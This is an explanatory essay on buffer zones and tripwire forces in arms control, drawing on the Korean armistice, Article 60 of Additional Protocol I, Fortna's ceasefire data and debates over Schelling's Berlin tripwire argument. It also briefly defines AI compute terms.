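# Buffer zones and tripwires in arms control, and why they last or fail

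## What are buffer zones and tripwires?

The border between North and South Korea has both a buffer zone and a tripwire, two devices that rival states use to lower the risk of war. A buffer zone is an area between rivals where they limit their military forces or keep them out entirely. A tripwire is a defined act or measurement that should trigger a response announced in advance. Both ideas come from military strategy and arms control, and people have recently begun to apply them to artificial intelligence.

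The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953 with a truce between commanders. In *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953), the United Nations Command and the North Korean and Chinese commanders agreed to fix a line across the peninsula and withdraw two kilometres from it on each side. They had 72 hours to remove their troops, supplies and equipment. The US National Archives record *Korean Armistice Agreement* gives the width of the resulting buffer zone as 4,000 metres and notes that the truce was never a permanent peace treaty. The zone's stated purpose is to prevent incidents "which might lead to a resumption of hostilities". This has more to do with sentries and patrols than with invasions, since a column of vehicles at 40 km/h would cross four kilometres of open ground in six minutes.

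Neither side may commit a hostile act within, from or against the zone. Nobody may cross the central line without permission from a joint military commission, and each side may have at most 1,000 people in the zone at once for civil administration and relief. Some civilians live there. Katz's *Between Here and There* (2017), a legal study of buffer zones, mentions the South Korean village of Taesung-dong, which lies entirely inside the zone. It also notes that violations have recurred throughout the zone's existence.

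South of the strip are the South Korean army and 28,500 US troops. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in July the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a defence bill that would forbid using its funds to reduce the US force below that number. A large North Korean attack would probably kill some of these Americans and so draw the United States into the war, which is the idea behind a tripwire.

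### Buffer zones, demilitarised zones and buffer states

Military and legal definitions of a buffer zone differ. Katz quotes two from the US Department of Defense: an area that a peace operations force controls and that the warring forces have left, and an area "used for safety in military operations". Katz objects that many buffer zones have no peacekeepers, such as the one between Sudan and South Sudan, which the two governments police themselves. Katz instead defines a buffer zone as a region where the state that owns the land has given up some of its autonomy, willingly or not, because of outside pressure or humanitarian intervention. This definition includes the land along the Gaza border where Egypt demolished thousands of homes to stop smuggling, and even the fences that Spain built around Ceuta and Melilla to keep migrants out. It is too broad for arms control, where it is more useful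 to define a buffer zone narrowly as ground between rivals with limits on the forces there.

A demilitarised zone is a buffer zone that rivals set up by agreement and in which they ban troops, weapons or fortifications. The no-go strip inside Gaza that Katz describes was a buffer zone but not a demilitarised zone, because Israel imposed it. The Ukrainian outlet Fakty ICTV also treats agreement as essential in *Що таке демілітаризована зона* ("What is a demilitarised zone", 2026), written for readers who have heard talk of such a zone in the Donbas as part of a peace deal. An area between two armies does not qualify until the parties have agreed on its status. The agreement need not move a border or make the territory neutral, and it can be partial, for instance banning only heavy weapons or new fortifications.

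Definitions differ on how empty a zone must be. *Demilitarized Zones*, an entry in the United Nations' library thesaurus, excludes all weapons and military installations, while the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Demilitarized zones* allows fixed installations to remain as long as nobody uses them for hostile purposes. Zones also differ in how they treat civilians. Katz classes the UN buffer zone in Cyprus as "exclusionary", meaning that it keeps out everyone, not just soldiers. Width can vary even within one zone. Fakty ICTV reports that the Cyprus zone is about 180 km long and ranges in width from a few metres, in parts of Nicosia, to several kilometres.

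A buffer state is a whole country between two rivals, as Fazal (2004) uses the term in *State Death in the International System*. People often confuse it with a buffer zone. Menon and Snyder (2017), for example, describe a debate among politicians and pundits about making Ukraine a "buffer zone" between Russia's sphere of influence and the West's, though Ukraine is a country with its own government and army. The difference matters because a buffer state can rearm, change allies or invite one of the rivals in, so a deal about it has to hold for three governments rather than two.

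### Article 60

The law of war has its own rules for demilitarised zones, in Article 60 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of international armed conflicts. Article 60 forbids the parties to a conflict to extend their military operations into a zone they have agreed to demilitarise, if doing so would break the agreement. The agreement has to be express, but it can be oral or written, and two matching declarations are enough. The parties can make it in peacetime or after the fighting has started. It should describe the zone's limits as precisely as possible and, if necessary, set out how the zone will be supervised.

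The zone should normally meet four conditions:

- all combatants have left, along with all mobile weapons and mobile military equipment;
- nobody makes hostile use of fixed military installations;
- neither the authorities nor the population commit acts of hostility;
- any activity linked to the military effort has ceased.

The last of these is vague. It is unclear whether a railway or a steelworks would count, for example, and Article 60 leaves the parties to agree on what it means. Police may stay to keep order. The parties may also agree in advance that, if the fighting comes close, none of them will use the zone for military operations or unilaterally revoke its status. If one party commits a material breach, the other is released from its obligations under the agreement and the zone loses its status, but the people in it keep whatever protection they have under the rest of the law of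 war.

According to a 1987 commentary on the protocol, cited by Katz, the drafters of Article 60 wanted to protect the people living in an area during a war. They did not have in mind the demilitarised zones in Korea or between Israel and its neighbours. The Korean zone, the best known in the world, exists to keep two armies apart during a truce. Katz adds that a zone which dissolves on "any mundane breach" will not last long. This overstates the case a little, since the breach has to be material, but the Korean armistice does handle violations differently. They go to a joint commission whose job is to settle them "through negotiations".

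### Distance and response

A buffer adds distance or delay, while a tripwire adds a promised response. Even if nobody has promised to respond, an army still has to cross the empty strip, and other people can see it coming. A tripwire with no response behind it is just a line on a map or a few soldiers in a vulnerable position.

The most familiar kind of tripwire is a force of soldiers too small to stop an attack, which a state stations where an attack would hit it. Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, describe and reject the reasoning behind such forces: the deaths of the troops would enrage the American public, the United States would then intervene in strength, and an enemy who foresees this will not attack. The most famous case is the small American garrison in Cold War Berlin, which Poast, Reiter and Hodges (2021) discuss as Thomas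 Schelling's example in *Tripped Up About Tripwires*.

Whether a garrison is a tripwire force depends on how it compares with the attack it would face, not just on its headcount. By that test, the 28,500 Americans alongside the South Korean army are hard to classify. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and Poast worry that faith in tripwires could lead Washington to cut its troops in South Korea in the belief that a smaller force would still trigger American involvement. That worry makes sense only if the present force does more than trigger involvement.

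A tripwire can also be a written clause instead of a deployment of soldiers, as in the Korean armistice. Each side had ten days to remove its forces from the other's rear areas and coastal islands. If it missed the deadline without an agreed and valid reason, the other side gained "the right to take any action which it deems necessary" for security and order. This is a weak tripwire, because it permits a response but does not require one. Diplomats have a firmer version for sanctions, called a snapback, which restores suspended penalties without a new agreement among all the parties.

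Many arrangements use both devices. An empty strip makes it easier to tell when a tripwire has been crossed, since troops have no innocent reason to be there, and any delay in crossing it gives others time to carry out the response. But the two can also conflict, because a buffer moves soldiers back from the line and a tripwire force has to be in the attacker's way. In Korea, American troops are behind the buffer but close enough for a serious attack to reach them.

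Buffer zones and tripwires can also take the form of limits on troops and weapons. Under the Korean armistice, each side could bring soldiers into Korea only to replace those who left, one for one, and no more than 35,000 in any month. It could replace aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition piece for piece, with the same type and the same effectiveness. All replacements had to pass through named ports of entry, where inspection teams from neutral nations would supervise them. A United Nations document on the armistice lists these limits alongside the demilitarised zone as safeguards against renewed fighting.

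A capability buffer is an agreed or imposed distance between what a state can do now and a dangerous capability. The usual measure is breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach the banned capability after deciding to break the limit. If a state would need twelve months to build a banned weapon and inspectors would need three months to notice, everyone else would have nine months to react. A deal can also include a time limit called a sunset clause, a treaty term that ends an obligation on a fixed date.

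The Korean armistice supplies three of the six examples below, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Built from | Buffer | Tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Each side withdraws 2 km from the line (Korea) | A government announces that it will respond if troops enter the strip |
| Numbers | No net increase in troops or weapons (Korea) | A count above an agreed cap frees the other side to build up |
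| Time | A limit keeps each side twelve months from a banned weapon | Forces still in place after ten days give the other side a right to act (Korea) |

### Commitment problems and guarantors

Suppose two rivals both prefer to keep a strip of land empty today, but five years later one of them has rearmed faster and could easily seize it. If the weaker side can foresee this when signing, even a sincere promise from the stronger side doesn't help much, because the stronger side's interests will have changed by then and no police force can make it keep its word. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a deal when one side will later gain by breaking it, and it can arise even if nobody lies. The weaker side may refuse to sign, or may seize the strip first.

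Fazal finds the same problem with buffer states. The two rivals cannot credibly commit to sparing the country between them, which Fazal argues makes such countries particularly vulnerable to "being coerced out of existence". Tripwires also have a commitment problem, but it lies with the state that makes the threat. A government that promises in peacetime to fight for an ally may prefer not to once the ally is attacked. A tripwire force puts that government's own soldiers in the path of the attack, which in theory makes it harder for the government to back out.

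Rivals who cannot trust each other sometimes bring in a guarantor, an outside state or body that promises to act if someone breaks the arrangement. Britain and Italy did this in 1925 for Germany's western frontier, including the demilitarised Rhineland. The Korean armistice provides only for monitors, who watch and report. Its Military Armistice Commission had ten officers, five from each side, and no chairman, so neither side could outvote the other. A second commission had four senior officers, who came from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commanders who signed the armistice, and their successors, remained responsible for enforcing it. A guarantor would have had a commitment problem of its own, because it too would have had to keep its promise later, when doing so might be a heavy burden.

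### Terms from computing

In AI policy, governments often try to limit computing power. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into making an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do that many, and a thousand such chips working perfectly together would need less than four days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies, and some laws already contain one. A capability threshold is a tested ability of an AI system at which its developer or a regulator must act. A chokepoint technology is a product that many others depend on and that few suppliers can make. The standard example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography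 machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips and which only ASML of the Netherlands sells commercially.

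## Why do rivals agree to buffer zones, and do the zones prolong peace?

An army that withdraws from a buffer zone gives up ground it may have fought for, often including its best defensive positions, and has to trust the other side not to move in. Rivals may accept a zone anyway because neither will let the other have the land. According to The Irish Times' *Inside negotiators’ search for compromise on Ukraine territory* (2026), Russia demanded that Ukraine hand over the part of the Donetsk region it still held, a strip about 80 km long and 64 km wide, and Ukraine refused to withdraw unilaterally. Officials discussed making the strip a demilitarised zone that neither army would control.

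More often, the case for a zone is security. A zone can give the defender warning, prevent accidental clashes, make hostile intentions easier to read, and lower the chance that a surprise attack succeeds. These benefits overlap, but they don't all require the same kind of zone, and a strip far too narrow to provide one benefit can still provide another.

### What a zone changes

Warning time is the easiest benefit to calculate. A column of vehicles that has to stay together and look out for mines might manage 20 km/h. At that speed it would cross the 4 km Korean zone in 12 minutes and a 200 km zone in 10 hours. But if observers need an hour to confirm an attack and the government needs three more to decide what to do, the 200 km zone leaves six hours to move troops, and any zone narrower than 80 km leaves none.

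Missiles and drones can cross a buffer zone much faster than ground forces. An attack drone flying at 180 km/h covers 200 km in 67 minutes, and a ballistic missile averaging 1.5 km a second covers it in a little over two minutes. A wide zone still delays an invasion, because neither weapon can occupy territory, but both can hit the defender's reserves during the hours of delay. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a RAND Corporation report (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), suggests that advances in weapons might require a much wider demilitarised zone in Ukraine than in past cases. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) expects a buffer along a line of contact of more than 1,000 km, but only 15 km wide, which the same column would cross in 45 minutes.

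Drones also help the defender because they, like satellites, can spot an army assembling long before it reaches the zone. GCSP expects that monitors in Ukraine will need to watch areas behind the front lines as well as the buffer. Much of the useful warning would probably come from those rear areas.

A narrow strip can still keep accidents from turning into wars. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, explains that each side in a ceasefire holds its fire because it expects the other to shoot back. But if a nervous patrol strays over the line and kills someone, the other side feels it has to retaliate, and the fighting spreads. Even leaders who suspect a mistake may think it too risky to let it pass. If the patrols are kilometres apart, most of these incidents never happen. China and Vietnam had no peacekeepers between them after their 1979 war, and their border skirmishes grew until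 the fighting of the 1980s had killed about 3,000 people. Fortna accepts that nobody can know whether a buffer would have prevented this.

A buffer zone can also cause new disputes. Israel and Syria had demilitarised areas between them after 1949 but never agreed on who owned the land. Arab and Jewish farmers clashed there, and Israel started civil engineering projects that Syria contested, often by force.

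A demilitarised zone can help a government judge its neighbour's intentions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour will attack this year, and then sees tanks near the border. An attacker would put tanks there with, say, 90% probability, and a peaceful neighbour might do so for an exercise with 45% probability. The sighting should raise the government's estimate only to 18%. Now suppose the tanks are inside a demilitarised zone, where an attacker would be just as likely to send them but a peaceful neighbour would do so perhaps 2% of the time. The estimate should rise to 83%. The difference comes from the ban rather than the zone's width, so a zone four kilometres wide can work as well as one 200 kilometres wide. The effect disappears if violations become routine, because tanks in the zone are then no stronger evidence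 of an attack than tanks anywhere else.

A state's willingness to accept a buffer zone can indicate its intentions. Fortna argues that a state only waiting for a chance to attack will be less willing to accept intrusive peacekeepers, and that expelling them clearly signals hostility, as when Egypt told the UN force in Sinai to leave in 1967.

Warning and clear signals matter mostly because they make surprise attacks harder. An army attacking across a zone has to assemble, enter the zone and cross it, and the defender may notice and prepare at each step. An attacker that meets prepared troops is less likely to win, and if it foresees this, it may not attack. Fear can also start a war that neither side wants, because a government that expects an attack may strike first if doing so brings a big advantage. A zone that reduces that advantage gives both sides less reason to rush into an attack.

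### A worked choice

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack a neighbour over a prize worth 100. Each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. The existing settlement gives the state 35 and the neighbour 65. Attacking is worth 100 times the state's chance of winning, minus 15, so the state does better by attacking whenever that chance is above 50%.

With a 60% chance of winning, attack is worth 45 and the state attacks. A buffer zone that cuts the chance to 40% makes attack worth only 25, so the state keeps the settlement. If the state then rearms and its chance rises to 55% despite the zone, attack is worth 40. The zone may still lower the chance by 20 points, from 75% to 55%, but that is no longer enough to prevent an attack.

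| Situation | Chance of winning | Value of attacking | Value of settlement | Attacker's share in deals that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zone | 60% | 45 | 35 | 45 to 75 |
| Zone | 40% | 25 | 35 | 25 to 55 |
| Zone, stronger attacker | 55% | 40 | 35 | 40 to 70 |

The last column takes the neighbour into account. Without a zone, the neighbour has a 40% chance of winning and expects 25 from war, so it would rather give up as much as 75 than fight. The attacker wants at least 45, so both sides prefer a settlement between 45 and 75 to war. The existing settlement gives the attacker only 35. The zone shifts the range down until it includes 35, and the attacker's growing strength shifts it up again.

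On these numbers alone, a state that could get 45 by attacking would not agree to a zone that leaves it with 35. It might agree if it feared an attack itself, was unsure of its 60% chance of winning, or had an outside power pressing it to agree. The neighbour could also raise the attacker's share to 46 in exchange for a zone. The neighbour would then keep 54, far more than the 25 it expects from war, and the zone would make it harder for the attacker to demand more the next year. This may be one reason zones are so often part of a larger bargain.

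Several changes could prevent the attack in the third row. The neighbour could offer more than 40, the two sides could widen the zone until the chance of winning fell below 50%, or a guarantor could threaten a response that would cost the attacker more than 5. Each requires someone to act after the balance has changed, when the stronger side has less reason to cooperate.

### Fortna's ceasefires

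Single cases are a poor guide to whether zones work. Large-scale war has not returned to Korea since 1953, but Korea also has two large armies and an American garrison, which could also explain the absence of war. The best-known statistical evidence comes from *Scraps of Paper?*, in which the American political scientist Fortna (2003) asked why peace lasts after some wars between states and collapses after others, and whether the contents of the ceasefire agreement make a difference.

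Fortna's 2004 article lists 48 ceasefires, each between two states, in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. By the start of 1998, when the data end, 21 of them had collapsed into another war. She counts any real break in the fighting, even if war soon resumed, because leaving out the quick failures would bias the results.

She uses hazard analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the risk that war breaks out in a given period if peace has lasted until then. A peace that was still holding in 1998 counts as having lasted at least that long, so she can include it even though its final length is unknown. The results are hazard ratios. A factor with a ratio of 2 doubles the risk of war, and one with a ratio of 0.75 cuts the risk by a quarter.

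The estimates also adjust for other things that make peace easier or harder to keep. The 2003 article's controls include how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were relative to each other. The 2004 article also adjusts for shifts in strength after the war, how often the two states had clashed before, whether they shared a border and whether the war had threatened either state's existence.

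Fortna found in 2003 that stronger agreements make peace last longer, after controlling for other factors. She lists demilitarised zones among the measures that help, along with peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outsiders and joint commissions for settling disputes.

We can be more confident in the direction of this finding than in its exact size, because the sample has only 48 ceasefires and many of them are not independent of each other. Nineteen come from the Arab-Israeli wars. Four are the same Korean armistice, because the list pairs the United States and South Korea separately with China and North Korea, so one demilitarised zone counts as four successes. In the 2004 article, Fortna adjusts her standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is, for this clustering, but the sample is still small.

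Demilitarised zones also tend to come with peacekeepers, so it is hard to separate their effects. When Fortna added zones and arms limits to her estimates for peacekeepers, the hazard ratios stayed the same, but the standard errors grew and some results missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The same overlap must make any separate estimate for zones less precise.

She does estimate the size of the effect for peacekeepers, whose presence cuts the risk of another war by more than 85%. This figure shouldn't be applied to demilitarised zones, but her method is useful for understanding both. In a simple count, however, war resumed more often when peacekeepers were present. It resumed after 18 of the 34 ceasefires with peacekeepers (53%) and 3 of the 14 without them (21%).

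Selection skews a raw comparison of peace with and without peacekeepers, because peacekeepers go where war is likely to return. They tend to arrive after wars that ended in a draw, which leaves a fragile peace. None went in after the most lopsided wars, such as North Vietnam's conquest of the South, which left nobody to fight again. The comparison therefore sets the hardest cases against some of the easiest. Comparing borders with and without demilitarised zones has the same problem, since two states that trust each other have little use for a zone.

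Fortna first estimates which conditions bring peacekeepers in, then adjusts for those conditions when she estimates how long peace lasts. She would have preferred to estimate both in a single model, but that requires a variable that predicts where peacekeepers go and is otherwise unrelated to whether peace lasts. She could not find one, because most of the reasons for sending peacekeepers also affect the prospects for peace.

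In *Peace Time* (2004), Fortna asks the same question about agreements as a whole and concludes that states usually invest more in them when peace is harder to keep. If so, a raw comparison makes zones look less useful than they are. The bias could also run the other way. Two governments that have privately lost the will to fight may sign a detailed agreement and then keep the peace, which would be wrongly attributed to the zone. Fortna rejects the objection that agreements merely reflect how likely war was anyway. Her controls weaken it, but they can adjust only for what a researcher can measure, and the will to fight is hard to measure.

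She counts a peace as failed if the two states go back to war anywhere, even away from the buffer zone. Israel and Syria count as having gone back to war in June 1982 because they fought in Lebanon, although the Golan Heights, where their buffer zone was, stayed quiet. The statistics can't show whether that zone worked or moved the fighting somewhere else. They also provide little evidence about recent weapons, because the latest ceasefire on the list, between Armenia and Azerbaijan, dates from 1994. That ceasefire still counted as a success in 1998, but it collapsed in 2020 in a war in which drones played a large part.

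### The balance of power behind a ceasefire

In the worked example, the zone failed because the attacker grew stronger. Fortna's 2004 study similarly found that shifts in relative strength after a war made it more likely to resume. She also cites an earlier study by political scientist Suzanne Werner, covering 1816 to 1992, which found that such shifts were the most important cause of renewed war. Werner found that war resumed more often when outsiders enforced the peace, but she warned that this may be because outsiders tend to guarantee the shakiest ceasefires.

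Werner and Yuen (2005) argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that a ceasefire lasts when its terms match what each side would expect to get by fighting on. If outsiders force a halt before the war has shown what each side could win, one side may soon think it could do better by force, and they find that such ceasefires are more likely to fail. Peace is more likely to last when one side had consistently won the battles, because both sides then have a similar idea of who would win if fighting resumed. They doubt that strong agreements can do much to preserve a peace whose terms don't fit the military balance.

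In the version of the worked choice without a zone, attacking is worth 45 and the settlement 35. Suppose a great power threatens sanctions that would lower the value of attacking by 12, to 33, and the state stops fighting. Two years later the great power loses interest, so attacking is worth 45 again and the settlement is still worth only 35. Charap and colleagues similarly advise that if outside pressure helps to stop the war in Ukraine, it has to continue for the long term, and that the ceasefire is more likely to collapse if either side thinks the pressure is fleeting.

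Fortna disagrees with Werner and Yuen about how much an agreement can achieve, but both could be right about different ceasefires. If a zone lowers a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that side attacks only when its chance is better than 50%, the zone prevents an attack only when the chance without it would be between 50% and 70%. Below that range the side would not attack anyway, and above it the side would attack despite the zone. A study that averages over all ceasefires could then find a modest effect even if zones had prevented a few wars outright. Testing this would require sorting the ceasefires by how tempted each side was to attack, and 21 failures are too few to divide so finely.

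### Are buffer zones futile?

Beehner and Meibauer (2016), in *The futility of buffer zones in international politics*, are much more pessimistic. They survey a wide range of examples, most of them from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Fortna studies measures that states adopted after wars with each other, while Beehner and Meibauer also consider buffer zones as instruments of outside intervention and power politics. A zone imposed by a stronger party lacks consent, so it could easily do worse than an agreed one.

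A survey of this sort can show that zones fail and how each one failed, but showing that zones make no difference would require a comparison with similar conflicts that had no zone. The selection problem applies here too. If rivals set up zones mainly where peace is fragile, one would expect many failures even if every zone had helped. The narrower claim, that a zone won't stop a government determined to attack, is hard to dispute, and Fortna says the same of peacekeepers. Menon and Snyder take a middle position, that buffers can work under certain conditions.

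Sceptics of buffer zones can naturally point to the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes from them that "vague buffer zones and unarmed monitors do not stop hostilities". Charap and colleagues note that the agreements did not properly define the security zone's coordinates and that the monitors had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, so entering the zone was not a clear sign of bad intent. The agreements also left Russia's reasons for intervening largely untouched, which gave Moscow little incentive to comply. Even a precisely defined zone might have failed for this last reason, so Minsk is good evidence against badly drafted zones but weaker evidence against zones in general.

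More recent data give some support to Fortna's view. Wise (2026), in *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive*, reports research using a University of Edinburgh database of written peace agreements, which found that violence stops for longer after ceasefires with longer-term commitments to reduce the capacity for violence. These commitments can include demilitarised zones, but also disbanding armed groups, outside monitoring and guarantees, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the zones. It is also a correlation, and parties who accept such commitments may already have been readier to stop fighting.

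For Ukraine, the more immediate objection is practical. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Mission impossible?* (2025), the Russian military analyst Kirill Mikhailov calls a buffer zone "rather meaningless without Russia's consent" and estimates that it would take more than 100,000 troops, which he thinks no country would want to send. Based on past peacekeeping missions, Charap and colleagues estimate about 100 people per kilometre, or roughly 330,000 for the whole conflict line of more than 3,300 km, including the coast and Ukraine's northern border. They call this impossibly high and recommend covering most of the distance with drones, tethered balloons, cameras and satellites. These could do much of the monitoring, but people would still have to meet local commanders and talk them out of retaliating.

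## Does stationing a small force abroad deter an attack?

During the Cold War, about 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, garrisoned West Berlin, which was surrounded by East Germany. They could not have stopped a Soviet attack. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that they could still deter one, because their deaths would guarantee that the fighting did not end in Berlin.

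American troops in Berlin served as a tripwire. The usual reasoning was that their deaths in an attack would bring the United States into the war, so Soviet leaders would leave the city alone. Schelling thought the United States would fight more to protect its honour and reputation than because of public anger. Berlin suited the argument well because it was so small that the West could not overlook even a minor encroachment.

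*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack, 2018) explains that the argument arose from a problem with nuclear threats. Nobody doubted that the United States could destroy Soviet cities, but it was unclear whether it would do so for an ally, knowing that its own cities would be next. Soldiers in the path of the attack made the threat more believable, which a written promise cannot do, whether it is the 1925 Locarno guarantee of the Rhineland or an AI company's promise to pause. If the war is likely to stay non-nuclear, though, the attacker can also doubt whether help would arrive in time and win.

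An example with invented numbers shows how much deterrence depends on the public's reaction and on speed. Suppose that, compared with not attacking, seizing some territory is worth 100 to an attacker if no outside power intervenes and −60 if one does. The attacker will attack if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 62.5%. That chance is 50% without a garrison. If the outside power stations one there, an attack has an 80% chance of killing some of its soldiers.

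- If deaths raise the chance of intervention to 70%, the overall chance is 66%, and the attacker stays at home.
- If deaths raise it only to 53%, the overall chance is 52%, and the attack goes ahead.
- If the attacker can dig in before help arrives, so that intervention leaves it only 20 worse off, it will attack at any chance below 83%. Even the more effective garrison then fails.

### Do soldiers' deaths bring a country into a war?

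An attacker can sometimes overcome a small force without killing anyone. Britain had a small, lightly armed garrison on the Falkland Islands when Argentina invaded in 1982. The Argentine troops had orders to overcome resistance without inflicting British casualties, and in the initial invasion they bypassed or captured every British unit without killing anybody. Britain still sent a fleet and retook the islands. It was defending its own territory and had plenty of reason to fight without any dead soldiers, so the case fits poorly with the view that soldiers' deaths are the main reason a country fights back.

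Deaths can also lead to withdrawal. Poast and Reiter point to Lebanon in the early 1980s and Somalia in the early 1990s, where the United States withdrew after losing soldiers. In the autumn of 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. None of these cases is a clean test. The troops in Lebanon and Somalia were peacekeepers, and withdrawing them did not mean abandoning an ally to an invading army.

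Survey experiments allow a more controlled comparison. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018), the political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave describe one with 1,200 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant compared five pairs of imaginary crises in which one country attacked another. Fifteen details varied at random, including the number of US troops in the attacked country, so Ward and Musgrave could estimate each detail's separate effect on support for American intervention.

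| Detail of the crisis | Approximate change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present, compared with none | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present, compared with none | +3 |
| The victim has an alliance treaty with the United States | +5 |
| The UN Security Council approves | +5 |
| Even odds of success, compared with near-certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure, compared with near-certain success | −15 |
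| Several thousand US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −17 |

A few thousand troops raised support as much as tens of thousands did, which fits Schelling's view that a garrison needn't be large. But the effect is small. A quick conquest that made victory look unlikely would reduce support by about five times as much as the garrison had raised it.

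In these scenarios nobody had yet attacked the American troops, so the experiment measures the effect of their presence, not their deaths. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, tested hypothetical attacks on troops abroad. Across two experiments, such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed motivated more by a desire for revenge than by concern for America's reputation. In a real crisis, a public that wants revenge might settle for air strikes, even though freeing a conquered ally requires an army.

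The pair's later journal article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), used both the random-details design and vignettes, short stories that differ between groups of respondents. They concluded that the effect was "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume. An earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz gives Schelling's argument slightly more support. His respondents read about a president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing, and they disapproved more if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. However, their disapproval of the president for backing down doesn't show that they wanted to go to war.

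Reading about imaginary deaths is a weak substitute for experiencing real ones, and a president may decide to fight without waiting for the public. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. A government that accepts Schelling's argument will hold back even if the American public would not have reacted to the deaths. Others clearly don't accept it. Poast and Reiter quote a Chinese admiral who said in 2018, "What the United States fear most is taking casualties."

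### Berlin, Korea and Belgium

West Berlin is the usual proof that tripwire forces work, because the Soviet Union never attacked it. Poast and Reiter reply that Moscow never intended to, according to declassified records. Soviet and East German leaders discussed the East German economy, the flow of refugees to the West and the possibility of closing off access to the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. Berlin therefore no longer counts as the best-known success, but this doesn't make it a failure, since a good deterrent might stop leaders from ever considering an attack.

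American behaviour also fits Schelling's account poorly. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the US government saw that soldiers' deaths might draw it into a war it did not want, and took steps to make such deaths less likely.

Poast and Reiter argue that attackers care most about whether they can win quickly. An attacker that seizes its target before reinforcements arrive can fortify its gains, creating a fait accompli that would be hard to reverse. A small garrison cannot prevent this, but a force large enough to slow the attack might. They test the argument on Korea in 1949, Korea in 1950 and Belgium in 1914.

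In March 1949 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, a force that American officials privately called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him it would be over within days. When Stalin heard of the first American casualties that June, he urged Kim to hurry.

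The comparison is useful because the size of the American force changed while the countries and leaders stayed the same. But the Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. Poast and Reiter accept that the withdrawal alone did not cause the invasion. They are less convinced by the popular explanation that Secretary of State Dean Acheson invited the attack with a speech in January 1950 that left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter, because Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen.

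Stalin's reasons in 1949 are also harder to classify than Poast and Reiter suggest. He worried that American troops would "interfere in case of hostilities". He could have meant that 20,000 soldiers would slow the North Koreans down, but he could equally have meant that their presence would bring the United States into the war, as Schelling argued. The United States did intervene within days of the attack in 1950, which went ahead because Stalin hoped to win before American help could matter.

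The Belgian case is a counterfactual, since Britain had no troops in Belgium in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, and needed to capture the fortress city of Liège first. The Belgian chief of staff thought defending Liège would take 60,000 men, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked, and the city fell two days behind the German schedule. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, had written in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the British army were present.

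Poast and Reiter argue that a small British force would have made little difference because Germany's generals already expected Britain to fight and thought it would arrive too late. A tripwire adds little to a threat the attacker already believes. A large force might have upset the timetable, but the idea that it would have prevented the war is much more speculative. It would have had to be in the right place, Belgium's neutrality was an obstacle to sending it, and Germany's civilian leaders cared more about keeping Britain out than its generals did.

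### When might a small force work?

Slack, a US Air Force officer, wrote his dissertation before Poast and Reiter published their criticism, but it contains the fullest case against them. He argues that a small force can deter a conventional war under two conditions. The first is nationalism in the country that sent the troops, which creates pressure to respond if another state's army kills them. Slack thinks nationalism is universal among modern states, so an attacker will understand the danger without being told. The second is what he calls the capacity to escalate, meaning that the sender can bring enough reinforcements to the ally's territory after the war has begun.

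If both conditions hold, the attacker can expect to lose its gains or get stuck in a long war of attrition. Slack uses Cyprus as an example of a case where the second condition was missing. Turkey invaded in 1974 despite the presence of British troops, and Britain lacked the capacity to escalate.

The second condition brings Slack closer to his critics than his conclusion suggests, because both sides think that an attacker considers both the garrison and the army behind it. They disagree about whether reinforcements can deter an attack if they would arrive after the attacker has taken territory. Slack thinks they can. Poast and Reiter think that by then the attacker may be too well dug in, and the sender's public too discouraged, for a counter-attack to be likely.

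Korea in 1950 looks like a serious problem for Slack, since the United States turned out to have both the will and the means to come back. He could answer that the case doesn't count because his definition of a tripwire requires a combat force, and the few hundred Americans left in South Korea were mainly military instructors. Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, defines a tripwire by the risk to the troops rather than their number. A thousand soldiers in barracks far from the front may therefore be a worse tripwire than a hundred at a border crossing.

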